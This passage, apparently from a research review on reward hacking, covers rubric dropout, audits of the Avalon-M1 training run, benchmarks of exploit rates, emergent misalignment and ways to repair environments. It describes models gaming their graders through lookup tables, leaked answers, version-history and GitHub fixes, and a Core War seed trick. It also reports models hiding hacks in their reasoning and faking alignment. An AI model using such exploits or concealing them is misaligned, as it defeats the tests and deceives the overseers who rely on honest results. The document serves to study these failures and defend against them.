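with weights wᵢ and marks sᵢ as before. The judge marks the whole rubric in a single call anyway, so the method needs no extra calls. All 16 answers that the model writes to one prompt face the same criteria, which keeps the comparison between them fair.

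Dropout makes a lead on a single criterion less reliable. Suppose one answer leads its group by 6 points on one criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out, both leads average 3, but the first is always either 0 or 6 (standard deviation 3), while the second usually stays close to 3 (standard deviation about 1.2). Training therefore gets a noisier signal from an answer that relies on one trick. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

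The table shows results for their largest model, which has 8 billion parameters. Each figure except the peak is an average over steps 400 to 600. "Overclaimed" is the share of criteria that the training judge accepted and the stronger judge rejected.

| Questions | Criteria dropped | Peak, stronger judge | Later average, stronger judge | Overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
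| Medical | About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medical | About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

The medical score peaks at almost the same level with and without dropout, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would have gained little from dropout. It mainly helps developers who cannot tell when to stop, and even then it only slows the decline. With half the criteria dropped, the science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

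The medical gains may be partly chance. Yang and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with about 50% dropout. The later average was 26.2% in the first run and 23.1% in the repeat, compared with 23.2% without dropout. The science gains for the largest model are bigger, but each comes from a single run.

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which weakens ordinary dropout. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. In the reported comparisons, it raised the stronger judge's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points more than ordinary dropout did. The largest gain was on the 4-billion-parameter medical model, but in the other pair of runs on that model, ordinary dropout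 scored 1.1 points higher.

Dropout is meant to counter compensation. Late in the ordinary science run, every answer reached the length limit, and the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists. Dropout cannot add a missing criterion, so it offers little protection against an exploit that satisfies the whole rubric.

### The Avalon-M1 audits

Limits on optimisation reduce the damage from an exploit, but someone still has to find it. Zarov and colleagues describe in unusual detail how they found exploits while training Avalon-M1-Mini, a 120-billion-parameter model. The model works as a team in which one agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists. They trained it in 147 environments, with tasks such as building software and forecasting.

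The developers had checked the environments before launch. During training, they audited the rollouts every one to three days, with 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in each round. By the end, they had merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Each round had four kinds of check:

- Rules that should hold everywhere. For example, a session should not have two final results, and every reward should be a finite number.
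- Failure rates, meaning the share of sessions lost to technical errors.
- Signs of known tricks, such as reading the grader's files or downloading code from a hosting site.
- Score patterns. The auditors looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, and for the three best sessions in each environment they reconstructed the submitted work and examined what it did.

The score patterns are the most useful for finding unfamiliar exploits, because an auditor doesn't need to know the trick in advance. Three sessions from each of 147 environments make 441 sessions, a small fraction of the total, and these are likely to include any successful exploit, because it earns a high reward. But an exploit that earns an ordinary score could escape notice.

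The table lists the problems that the developers classed as reward hacks. An environment can appear in more than one row.

| Problem | Example | Environments fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked reference answers | Feedback named the hidden tests | 60 |
| Constant-answer floors | Always reporting an error earned most of the score | 16 |
| Delegation | A program supposedly written from scratch called an existing tool | 15 |
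| Recoverable solutions | The correct fix remained in the project's version history | 14 |
| Reward design | The reward grew with the number of tool calls | 11 |
| Lookup tables | A program stored the expected outputs | 2 |

These are the developers' own figures. Many of the 305 fixes dealt with crashes, broken tasks or incorrect grading rather than exploits, and the total cannot show how many exploits the auditors missed.

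#### Combinations in the audit

The categories don't record how many ingredients each exploit needed, but the descriptions show that some were combination exploits. In one task, the team had to write a C compiler. It was deliberately given access to the public test programs and to gcc, an existing compiler needed for assembling and linking code. To catch stored answers, the environment also tested altered copies of the programs, but these differed from the originals only in names and spacing.

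One agent ran gcc on the public programs and stored the outputs in a table. It indexed the table by a version of each program that ignored names and spacing, so the table still worked on all 518 altered programs. This scored 1,247, while the best honest attempt scored 289. The exploit needed the public programs, gcc and weak alterations, and the developers had a sensible reason for including each.

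In another case, a server supposedly written in the programming language Rust was really running Python. A restricted environment should have prevented this, but it had failed to start, and the grader had silently continued without it. A copy of Python had also remained on the machine. Either mistake alone might have been harmless.

#### Constant-answer floors

A constant-answer floor is the score an agent can get by giving the same response every time. In a graphics task, the expected result was a compilation failure in 93% of the visible test cases for compiling small programs. The three best scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, and a graphics driver that always reported failure earned about 80% of each. The best honest driver scored 0.37.

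In a task on running WebAssembly, a format for compiled programs, printing "error" every time earned 75% of the best honest score. The clue was that 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. In a chemistry task with a similar flaw, agents had to name the ingredients of a product. Repeating the product scored 0.67, while honest wrong answers averaged between 0.37 and 0.59.

The developers had a rule that trivial policies should score about zero, so they sometimes scaled the credit for easy cases by the success rate on the others. Suppose failure is the correct result in 93 of 100 cases. A program that always fails would normally score 93, but with this scaling it scores 93 × 0 = 0 because it gets none of the other 7 right. A program that gets all 93 and 4 of the other 7 right scores 93 × 4/7 + 4, or about 57.

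Repairs can also introduce errors. The developers fixed 23 environments where new checks had blocked honest work or where results had been hidden by mistake. They warn that a false score of zero is especially harmful, because the agent learns from it as if its work had failed.

### What an auditor can trust

Reading an agent's reasoning does not catch every exploit. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models with tests that a program could manipulate. They used a stricter set of tests only for auditing, not for the reward. They counted a submission as a confirmed hack if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed the strict ones.

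When the models had learned the tricks from earlier training documents, two of them hid or disguised the hack in their reasoning about 30% of the time. The other two did so nearly 100% of the time, although the reward did not favour concealment.

The strict tests had a gap too. Two of the models sometimes passed them, mostly by writing the expected test answers directly into the program. A separate evaluator can share a weakness with the reward, so an auditor needs several independent checks.

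### When training has already rewarded the exploit

An audit finds an exploit only after the agent has used it. If an exploit appears in one session in 1,000, a round of 10,000 to 100,000 sessions contains 10 to 100 examples, and training may have rewarded all of them. Critics argue that by the time developers fix the environment, the model may have learned something worse than the exploit.

The main evidence for this worry comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) knowingly trained models in exploitable programming environments. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat there went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a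 narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to much broader bad behaviour.

The most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model in its training prompts that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but it is less likely to become misaligned in other ways, perhaps because it no longer associates cheating with defying its developers.

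#### Attempts to repeat the result

Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave the model hints about how to cheat. They measured misalignment on a scale from 0 to 1 by averaging ten scores for behaviour such as blackmail, deceiving users and framing a colleague. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned than those that did not. With inoculation prompts, cheating models scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

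They also tried to protect the model by first training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model then described reward hacking more favourably, even when challenged, but this did not prevent wider misalignment once it learned to cheat. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models trained without the documents.

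Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, found less consistent effects. Their models learned to cheat reliably, but wider misalignment varied with the model and the test. One model framed a colleague in 65% of trials, but its misalignment rate was at most 5.5% on the other three reported tests. A comparison model trained without the exploits also drifted slightly towards misalignment. Inoculation prompting had no clear benefit, and the highest misalignment rates on two tests occurred with it.

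An earlier paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), also found a narrower effect. Models trained to reward hack scored 0% on its main test of misalignment but became more likely to deceive users about tools and to sabotage oversight. Avalon-M1-Mini is a less direct comparison because Zarov and colleagues did not set out to study this question. Its agents almost always refused harmful actions in safety tests, despite the exploits found during training. Their reporting to human overseers declined in two of three scenarios, but the experiments do not show why.

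These studies suggest that late detection carries a real risk of wider misalignment but does not regularly lead to it. They also suggest that the timing of an audit matters. Like the ProRubric researchers, Jose and Stastny trained the model by comparing several attempts at the same problem, so once every attempt cheated, the model had almost nothing left to learn. In the runs with the invented documents, misalignment stayed level after that point, so an audit then would have prevented little further change.

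#### Repairing the model as well as the reward

Developers who fix an environment and continue training, hoping that the model loses the habit, may hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When the prompt asked for the answer as Python text, a format that resembled the insecure training examples, the rate rose to 22.3%.

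The same weakness remained in models trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples. Inoculation prompting also left some hidden misalignment, which could be triggered by prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt, even if they had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the model learned from its own answers or from examples with reasoning, which are both closer to reinforcement learning. These experiments were supervised, meaning the model imitated examples, so they do not show how often the problem would follow an exploit found by an agent. But they give auditors a reason to test a repaired model in settings that resemble the faulty environment.

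Training on some exploits can also make a model more likely to use others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that GPT-OSS models used unfamiliar exploits more often after training on different ones, whether or not they were prompted to cheat. Qwen models did so only when prompted to cheat.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by returning to a copy of the model saved before the exploit appeared. This loses the training done since then and requires records that show when the exploit began. They would also have to remove the exploit from any code or notes that later agents can read. Hu and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ten passing programs from an agent that had learned to cheat. On other tasks, 84.9% of Claude's submissions were then confirmed hacks, compared with 0.4% of GPT-5.5's.

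## Do stronger agents find combinations that testers miss?

Systematic testing works best if exploits need few ingredients. No failure in the software records needed more than six factors, and the Motif trick needed at least four ingredients. Experts could probably review an array of strength six, but for on/off behaviours an array of strength ten needs at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 tests, and one of strength fifteen needs at least 32,768. If capable agents routinely combine ten or more ingredients, testers would have to rely more on searching with an optimiser or auditing during training.

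A simple calculation shows why people expect stronger agents to find combinations that testers miss. Suppose an exploit works only if the agent gets every part right, and the agent has the same independent chance of success on each part. An agent with a 50% chance per part completes a two-part exploit 25% of the time and a six-part exploit 1.6% of the time. An agent with a 90% chance completes them 81% and 53% of the time. The stronger agent is about 3 times as likely to complete the two-part exploit and about 34 times as likely to complete the six-part one.

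The claim that stronger agents are better at reward hacking can mean three different things:

- Frequency: they exploit flaws in a larger share of their attempts.
- Order: their exploits need more ingredients.
- Novelty: their exploits use something that no tester had listed.

A model that copies an exposed answer file in every attempt exploits the flaw frequently, but the exploit has order one, meaning it needs only one factor, and most testers would have thought of it. More frequent exploitation is therefore no argument against systematic testing, because the same tests would find the same flaws. Exploits of higher order require larger arrays. Novel exploits are the most serious problem, because no array can include a factor that is missing from the testers' list.

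### Sudden drops in true reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents of different sizes in four simulated environments, using nine flawed proxy rewards. With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents' networks grew, and with four of those five it fell suddenly.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden drop |
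|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID policy | Health costs weighted too little | No | No |
| COVID policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid (a video game) | Smooth movement weighted too little | No | No |
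| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting instead of the game score | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of financial cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic setting, the agent controlled a car joining a busy highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Its passengers never reached their destination, but the average speed rose because the many cars on the highway no longer had to make room.

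Like larger networks, more precise control in the traffic environment and better infection data in the COVID environment made agents stronger and tended to lower the true reward. In Riverraid, when smooth movement had too little weight, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did.

Testing a reward with a weak agent can miss these drops, because the behaviour of small networks did not predict that of larger ones. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tasks.

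These results support the claim about frequency, at least for small networks in simulations, but they are much weaker evidence about order. The traffic exploit needs only a car that stops and an average determined mostly by other cars, so a tester who scripted a stationary car would have found it.

### The Reward Hacking Benchmark

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models on longer tasks. The models could use a command line, Python, and files, but not the internet. The four families of tasks were building a data pipeline, investigating service logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Each family had six steps, such as cleaning the data, training a model on it, and evaluating that model on hidden data.

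A grader outside the models' workspace recomputed the correct results. Separately, fixed rules were used to search the record of each attempt for exploits, such as reading the grader's files, changing evaluation code or faking an earlier step. An attempt could therefore count as both correct and exploitative. When Thaman checked 50 flagged attempts by hand, 47 were real exploits, and a check of 50 unflagged attempts found none.

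In one task, the honest method of extracting records from a large log took about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the files, found an index meant for the grader and copied the answers in two calls. Thaman had not planted this flaw. The setup followed common practice in public benchmarks, where the agent can often access evaluation files.

The hard versions of the tasks required more honest work but offered the same opportunities to cheat.

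| Model | Tasks solved | Exploit rate, standard | Exploit rate, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
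| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The smallest rates may be unreliable because they don't fit the sample size described. Thaman describes 10 instances per family for each model. Even if every instance included all six steps, one exploit would be 1.7% of a family's 60 steps, yet the paper reports rates as low as 0.3% for single families, so the large gaps between models are more informative than the small ones.

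#### Sibling models

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training on text. V3 then learned mainly by imitating examples, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. They solved similar shares of the tasks, but R1-Zero's exploit rate was 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for V3. The gap was at least 11 percentage points in all four families.

Later training therefore seems to matter more here than general ability. The results for Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 also suggest this, since the models solved almost equal shares of the tasks but had exploit rates of 0% and 11.8%, respectively. The DeepSeek comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two DeepSeek models' later training also differed in other ways.

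#### Longer chains of tasks

Thaman also linked steps into chains of up to seven, where each step used the results of earlier ones. The exploit rate was low in chains of one or two steps, increased somewhat up to four, rose sharply to an average of 8.1% at five, and then levelled off.

The jump probably occurs because the fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see, so the agent can no longer confirm its own work. The sample is also small, with five chains of each length for each of 13 models, so 8.1% is about five chains out of 65.

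An agent can cheat on a long task without combining many behaviours. On the fifth step of a chain, for example, it can still cheat by opening one file. The chain results, like those for the hard versions, suggest that agents cheat more when honest work becomes harder or less certain to succeed.

#### Hardening the environment

Thaman then tested four defences, separately and together.

| Defence | Exploit rate | Reduction |
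|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | – |
| Random file names or codes in intermediate results | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| No access to files unrelated to the task | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Protected grader with strict rules for reading answers | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

The share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Most of the exploits therefore depended on weaknesses that ordinary precautions could remove.

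The separate reductions add up to 131%, above the combined 88%. If only one defence could stop each exploit, the two figures would be about equal, so more than one defence must have been able to stop some of them. This could be because an exploit needed several ingredients and each defence removed a different one, or because two defences blocked access to the same file. The figures therefore cannot settle the question of order.

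### Evidence from newer models

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) comes close to testing combinations directly. It gave coding agents 30 large projects, such as a database or an operating system kernel, with visible tests that checked each feature separately and hidden tests that used the same features together. In the database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test could require both in one query.

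Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, but they often failed the hidden ones. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in project size. Stronger models had smaller gaps, contrary to the idea that stronger agents exploit more.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but some of it may come from honest failures to make the features work together. Stronger models would make fewer such mistakes even if they cheated just as often. The gap also includes clear exploits, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests.

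*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) avoided this ambiguity by planting exploits in text-based games and recording when an agent used one. The exploits included a hidden solution file and a bug in the game's code. Average hack rates across 12 models ranged from 8.5% to 28.5% and had no simple relationship to skill. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 58.3% of the games it played without cheating and had a hack rate of 9.5%, while GLM-5.1 won 56.9% and had a hack rate of 25.9%.

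In a separate experiment, agents that remembered earlier games often needed several games to find the exploit, then used it in almost every later game. Testing them with a single short attempt would have underestimated what they could find.

#### A rise and then a fall

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent comparison and covers models up to GPT-6 Astra. Language-model judges read the records of 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks. They confirmed a violation only if they found a specific exploit, evidence that the agent had chosen it knowingly, and a connection between the exploit and the grade.

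The changes were largest on SWE-bench Pro, where agents repair real software projects. The table gives the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation.

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 Codex: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

A model that stops cheating may fail the task instead, which removes that task from its total. This explains little of the fall for Anthropic's models. On the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had violations in 24 and Fable 5.1 in 4.

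Luo and colleagues do not attribute the fall to better alignment. Most of the violations involved finding the correct fix in the project's version history, and the researchers had not ensured that every model had the same access to that history or to the internet. Unequal access could also explain the rise, so neither the rise nor the fall shows how ability alone affects cheating.

### How exploits distort measurements of ability

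Exploits can also make it hard to tell how strong an agent is. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard tools. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

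| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The highest of the three estimates is more than 20 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them robust. Counting cheating as failure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The estimate that leaves out cheating attempts is so uncertain partly because leaving them out removed all the data for several long tasks.

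In the same report, METR warned that a future model with far fewer visible faults might have learned to avoid detection. A rate of 0% for GPT-6 Astra could therefore mean that it cheated less, had less opportunity or hid its cheating better.

### What the evidence supports about frequency, order and novelty

Stronger agents cheat more often in some settings, but not as a general rule. Cheating seems to require some minimum ability. In one training environment described in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated only 8% of the time and showed little understanding of how its evaluator could be exploited. Above that minimum, training, task difficulty and access to flaws can matter more than ability. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about model size from differences in hacking rates.

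There is much less evidence on order. The closest evidence comes from *Invitations to Search* (2026), a study of prompts that lead coding agents to look for backdoors. Its exploit required an agent to understand the program that runs the tests, explore the files, recognise that one file could override the tests, and use it. The paper concludes that a model must be capable enough to complete this chain. But the newest models from one provider resisted every prompt that had worked on their predecessors, so ability alone did not determine what they did. The four steps are also not necessarily four ingredients, since exploring the files is only a way of finding the flaw.

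Most of the confirmed violations on SWE-bench Pro were simple, because an agent that can read the version history may need only a few commands to find the answer. However, Luo and colleagues describe a combination exploit by GPT-5.6 Sol. The task was to write a program for Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. The model read the simulator's code and found that the random numbers in each battle depended on the contents of the competing programs. It added a number to its program that didn't affect how the program played, tried different values in practice battles and kept the one with the best results.

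This case also supports the claim about novelty, since few testers would list a meaningless number in a program as a factor. Broader evidence is harder to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 70 SWE-bench Pro tasks where GPT-5.1 had none, and GPT-5.1 had violations on only one task where GPT-5.6 Sol had none. But most of the 70 involved the version history, which any careful tester could now list. Luo and colleagues report that new exploits mostly fit their existing categories, but those categories are broad. For example, "exploiting a flaw in the rules" covers the Core War trick but doesn't help a tester predict it.

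To measure novelty, testers would have to publish their list of factors before the agent starts, then check whether each exploit the agent finds can be described using those factors.

### Measuring the order of an exploit

None of these studies measured how many ingredients each exploit needed. Testers could do so by removing ingredients from a recorded exploit:

1. List everything the exploit might depend on, including the agent's actions, the parts of the reward and the features of the environment.
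2. Remove one item and repeat the agent's steps.
3. If the exploit still works, leave that item out. If it fails, put the item back.
4. Continue until removing any remaining item stops the exploit.
5. Repeat with the items in a different sequence, and use the smallest set found.

The last step matters when an exploit can work in more than one way. Suppose it works with A, B and C together, or with D alone. A tester who removes D first will be left with A, B and C, while one who removes A first will find that D is enough.

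For the Core War exploit, the likely results are as follows.

| Change | Would the same steps still work? |
|---|---|
| Choose the random numbers independently of the programs | No, because the added number would change nothing |
| Prevent practice battles | No, because the agent could not tell which value was best |
| Reject the meaningless number | No, although another harmless change might replace it |
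| Hide the simulator's code | Yes, because the steps do not need it once someone knows them |

Under these predictions, the exploit has an order of three. Access to the code affects whether an agent finds the exploit, but not whether the exploit works. Testers therefore need to repeat the recorded steps to measure the order, and rerun the agent to measure how easily it finds the exploit.

To compare generations of models, testers would give each model the same environments, tools and number of attempts. They could then report what share of each model's exploits needed one ingredient, two, three and so on, as researchers have done for software failures. The environments would have to include exploits that require a known number of ingredients and have no easier alternative, because an agent that can copy the answer from a file doesn't need to combine six ingredients. Each model would also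 need many attempts. If a model finds a six-ingredient exploit in 5% of attempts, testers need about 60 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

If the newest models still rarely found exploits with more than three or four ingredients, arrays of strength six would leave a comfortable margin. But if the typical number of ingredients rose with each generation of models, testers would have to keep increasing the strength of their arrays.

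## Does closing one exploit remove it or move it?

Developers who test a reward, search it for exploits or audit it during training all end up repairing it. The effect of a repair depends on what the agent does next. If the agent returns to the task, each repair leaves one fewer exploit, and testing and patching eventually produce a sound reward. If it switches to another exploit, developers can keep patching without getting closer to a sound reward, and only changing the property underlying the exploits will help.

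Suppose a reward has 20 exploits, and each repair leads the agent to m new ones on average. If m is below 1, the expected number of repairs is 20 / (1 − m), which is 20 when m is 0, 40 when it is 0.5 and 200 when it is 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the expected number is infinite.

A repair to the support desk can fail. The designers might forbid the agent to close a follow-up immediately after opening it. The agent can then open two follow-ups and alternate between closing the older one and opening another. It still fits ten openings and ten closings into its 20 actions and earns 30 points.

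Rewarding a closure only if somebody has worked on the ticket is a better repair. But opening a follow-up still earns a point, and closing one makes room for another, so an agent that only opens and closes follow-ups can open 11 in a session. The loop stops being the higher-scoring strategy only when the designers also stop rewarding follow-ups that are closed by the end of the session.

| Repair | Best score from follow-ups alone | Intended mix |
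|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 9 |
| No closing immediately after opening | 30 | 9 |
| Closing pays only if somebody worked on the ticket | 11 | 9 |
| In addition, opening pays only if the follow-up is still open at the end | 3 | 9 |

### The StarCraft agents

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate agent controls each unit on one side. According to *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), the goal is to win as many battles as possible, but the default reward also gives points for damaging and killing enemies. Researchers can instead choose a sparse reward, which gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

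Some enemy units have shields that slowly recharge, and the agents earned reward for damaging shields as well as health. Mikayel Samvelyan, who led the work on the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents stopped killing these enemies. Instead, they kept letting the shields recover and damaging them again.

Dharna and colleagues write that after the researchers patched this exploit, the agents exploited the simulator itself. The training program controlled the units only within a certain area. When the agents left that area, the computer player built into StarCraft II, which was fairly competent, took control and fought the battle for them. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought training was going well until they looked at the agents' behaviour. The researchers then changed the boundary so that the built-in player could no longer take over.

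The two exploits may have been separate flaws in the same environment, although telling them in that order makes it look as if one replaced the other. Jakob Foerster's first-hand account places the second exploit in the first experiments, which did not use the extra rewards for damage. Without those rewards, agents gain nothing from recharging shields, so the agents in those experiments had no shield exploit to abandon.

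The shield exploit also seems to have continued after the patch was released. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents in a battle of three ranged units against five shielded ones. After a little training, they won almost every time. Then their average reward rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable, apparently because they had learned to keep the enemies alive. Either the paper's version of the benchmark lacked the patch, or the patch did not work there.

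A potential-based reward would have closed the shield loop, because the agents would have lost a point for every point of shield the enemy recovered. The sparse reward would also have closed it. Neither would have stopped the agents from leaving the battle to the built-in player, since a win counts the same whoever does the fighting.

### What happened after repairs to Avalon-M1's environments

The evidence from the Avalon-M1 audits is stronger, because Zarov and colleagues kept training the agents after each repair. In some programming tasks, agents could read the correct fix in the project's version history, so the developers rebuilt those projects so that agents could not access anything later than the task's starting point.

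In one audit after this repair, 24 of 66 sessions in an environment called OpenSWE fetched the project or the fix from GitHub instead. Those sessions averaged a reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others, and collected about 87% of the total reward. In another environment, SWE-rebench V2, downloads accounted for 11 of the 19 perfect scores.

Zarov and colleagues do not report how many sessions used the network before the repair. Some agents may already have been downloading fixes, in which case the repair both exposed an existing exploit and drove agents towards it. Honest work still earned very little in either case.

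The developers could not disconnect the network because the tasks had to install software, so they wrote rules that allow or refuse individual sites, addresses and types of request. Even a site that seemed harmless could provide a way around the rules. For tasks in the Go programming language, the public server that supplies software packages also supplies later versions of the project under repair and copies of it under other owners' names, all of which can contain the fix. The rules had to refuse all of these before allowing anything else from that server.

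#### The compiler's lookup table

The compiler task described earlier followed a similar sequence. The developers first tried to defend against stored answers by changing the names and spacing in the test programs, but an agent got past this defence with a table that scored more than four times as much as the best honest attempt.

The agent had reduced each program to its sequence of tokens (the names, numbers and symbols that make up the code) and replaced every name with the same placeholder, so an altered copy looked identical to the original.

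The developers next tried changes that affect the tokens themselves, such as writing a number in another form, adding unnecessary brackets or inserting statements that do nothing. The table's miss rate rose from 0% to 98.6%. However, this result is for the old table, and an agent that trained against the new changes might learn to remove extra brackets too. Zarov and colleagues regard generating new programs for each build as the complete fix, because a table cannot contain the output of a program that did not exist when the agent made the table.

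### Closing the property

Zarov and colleagues summarise their experience as "Close the property, not the symptom". In the compiler task, the symptom was a table that still worked after the variable names were changed, and the property was that the compiler should work on unseen programs.

They applied the same rule to tasks that asked for a program written from scratch in a given language. Besides the Rust server that was really running Python, they found a Go program that contained a copied library under a new name, and a C compiler whose output called gcc. Blocking each trick separately would have left the next one open. For Rust, the developers instead check how the program was built:

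- The build rejects code that bypasses Rust's safety rules, because such code could start another program unnoticed.
- The finished program may not contain the standard functions for starting other programs.
- It may link only to approved libraries, and the build runs without a network connection.

This takes more work than a patch, and each language needs its own version. In OCaml, for example, build files can run code. The developers call fixes of this kind durable, but they give no figures for how often each kind of fix later failed.

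Zeng and colleagues made a more direct comparison. Before their hacker and fixer began work on the Terminal Bench tasks, they moved each verifier into a separate sandbox and copied over only the files it needed to grade. This blocks tricks in which the agent tampers with the verifier. They also ran up to 15 rounds of attack and repair without the separation. The table shows how often Claude Opus 5 then cheated successfully.

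| Defence | No hints | Given publicly known exploits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 95.4% |
| Repair rounds only | 33.3% | 82.0% |
| Separation only | 30.1% | 18.3% |
| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% |

Separation alone did about as well as all the repair rounds against an attacker without hints, and far better against one that knew the published tricks. But it did little against an attacker that could read the verifier's code, which still succeeded in 96.1% of attempts because closing one property leaves the others open.

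### Better judges with the same rubric

With rubrics, developers can fix the judge, the criteria or both. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, reports the effect of improving only the judge. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, once with the weak judge GPT-4o-mini and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, used only for evaluation, marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

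At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. In medicine, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with the weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong judge. Overall, the weak judge gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong judge. The most common error with both judges was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion.

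The strong judge removed most of the judging errors. Yet the panel, using the rubric, preferred the medical model trained with that judge to the untrained one on 85.8% of prompts, while judges of the same kind working without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

The ratings explain the disagreement. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for including particular content, and less than 9% checked that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent. After training, the model met many more of the content criteria and slightly fewer of the others.

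The exploit seems more likely to have remained than to have moved. The rubrics had the same gap under both judges, and overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge but only 0.95 with the strong one. If the model had exchanged one exploit for an equally harmful one, the two declines would have been similar. The evidence is limited because every judge was a language model and the researchers trained only one model for each setting.

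#### Making credit depend on content
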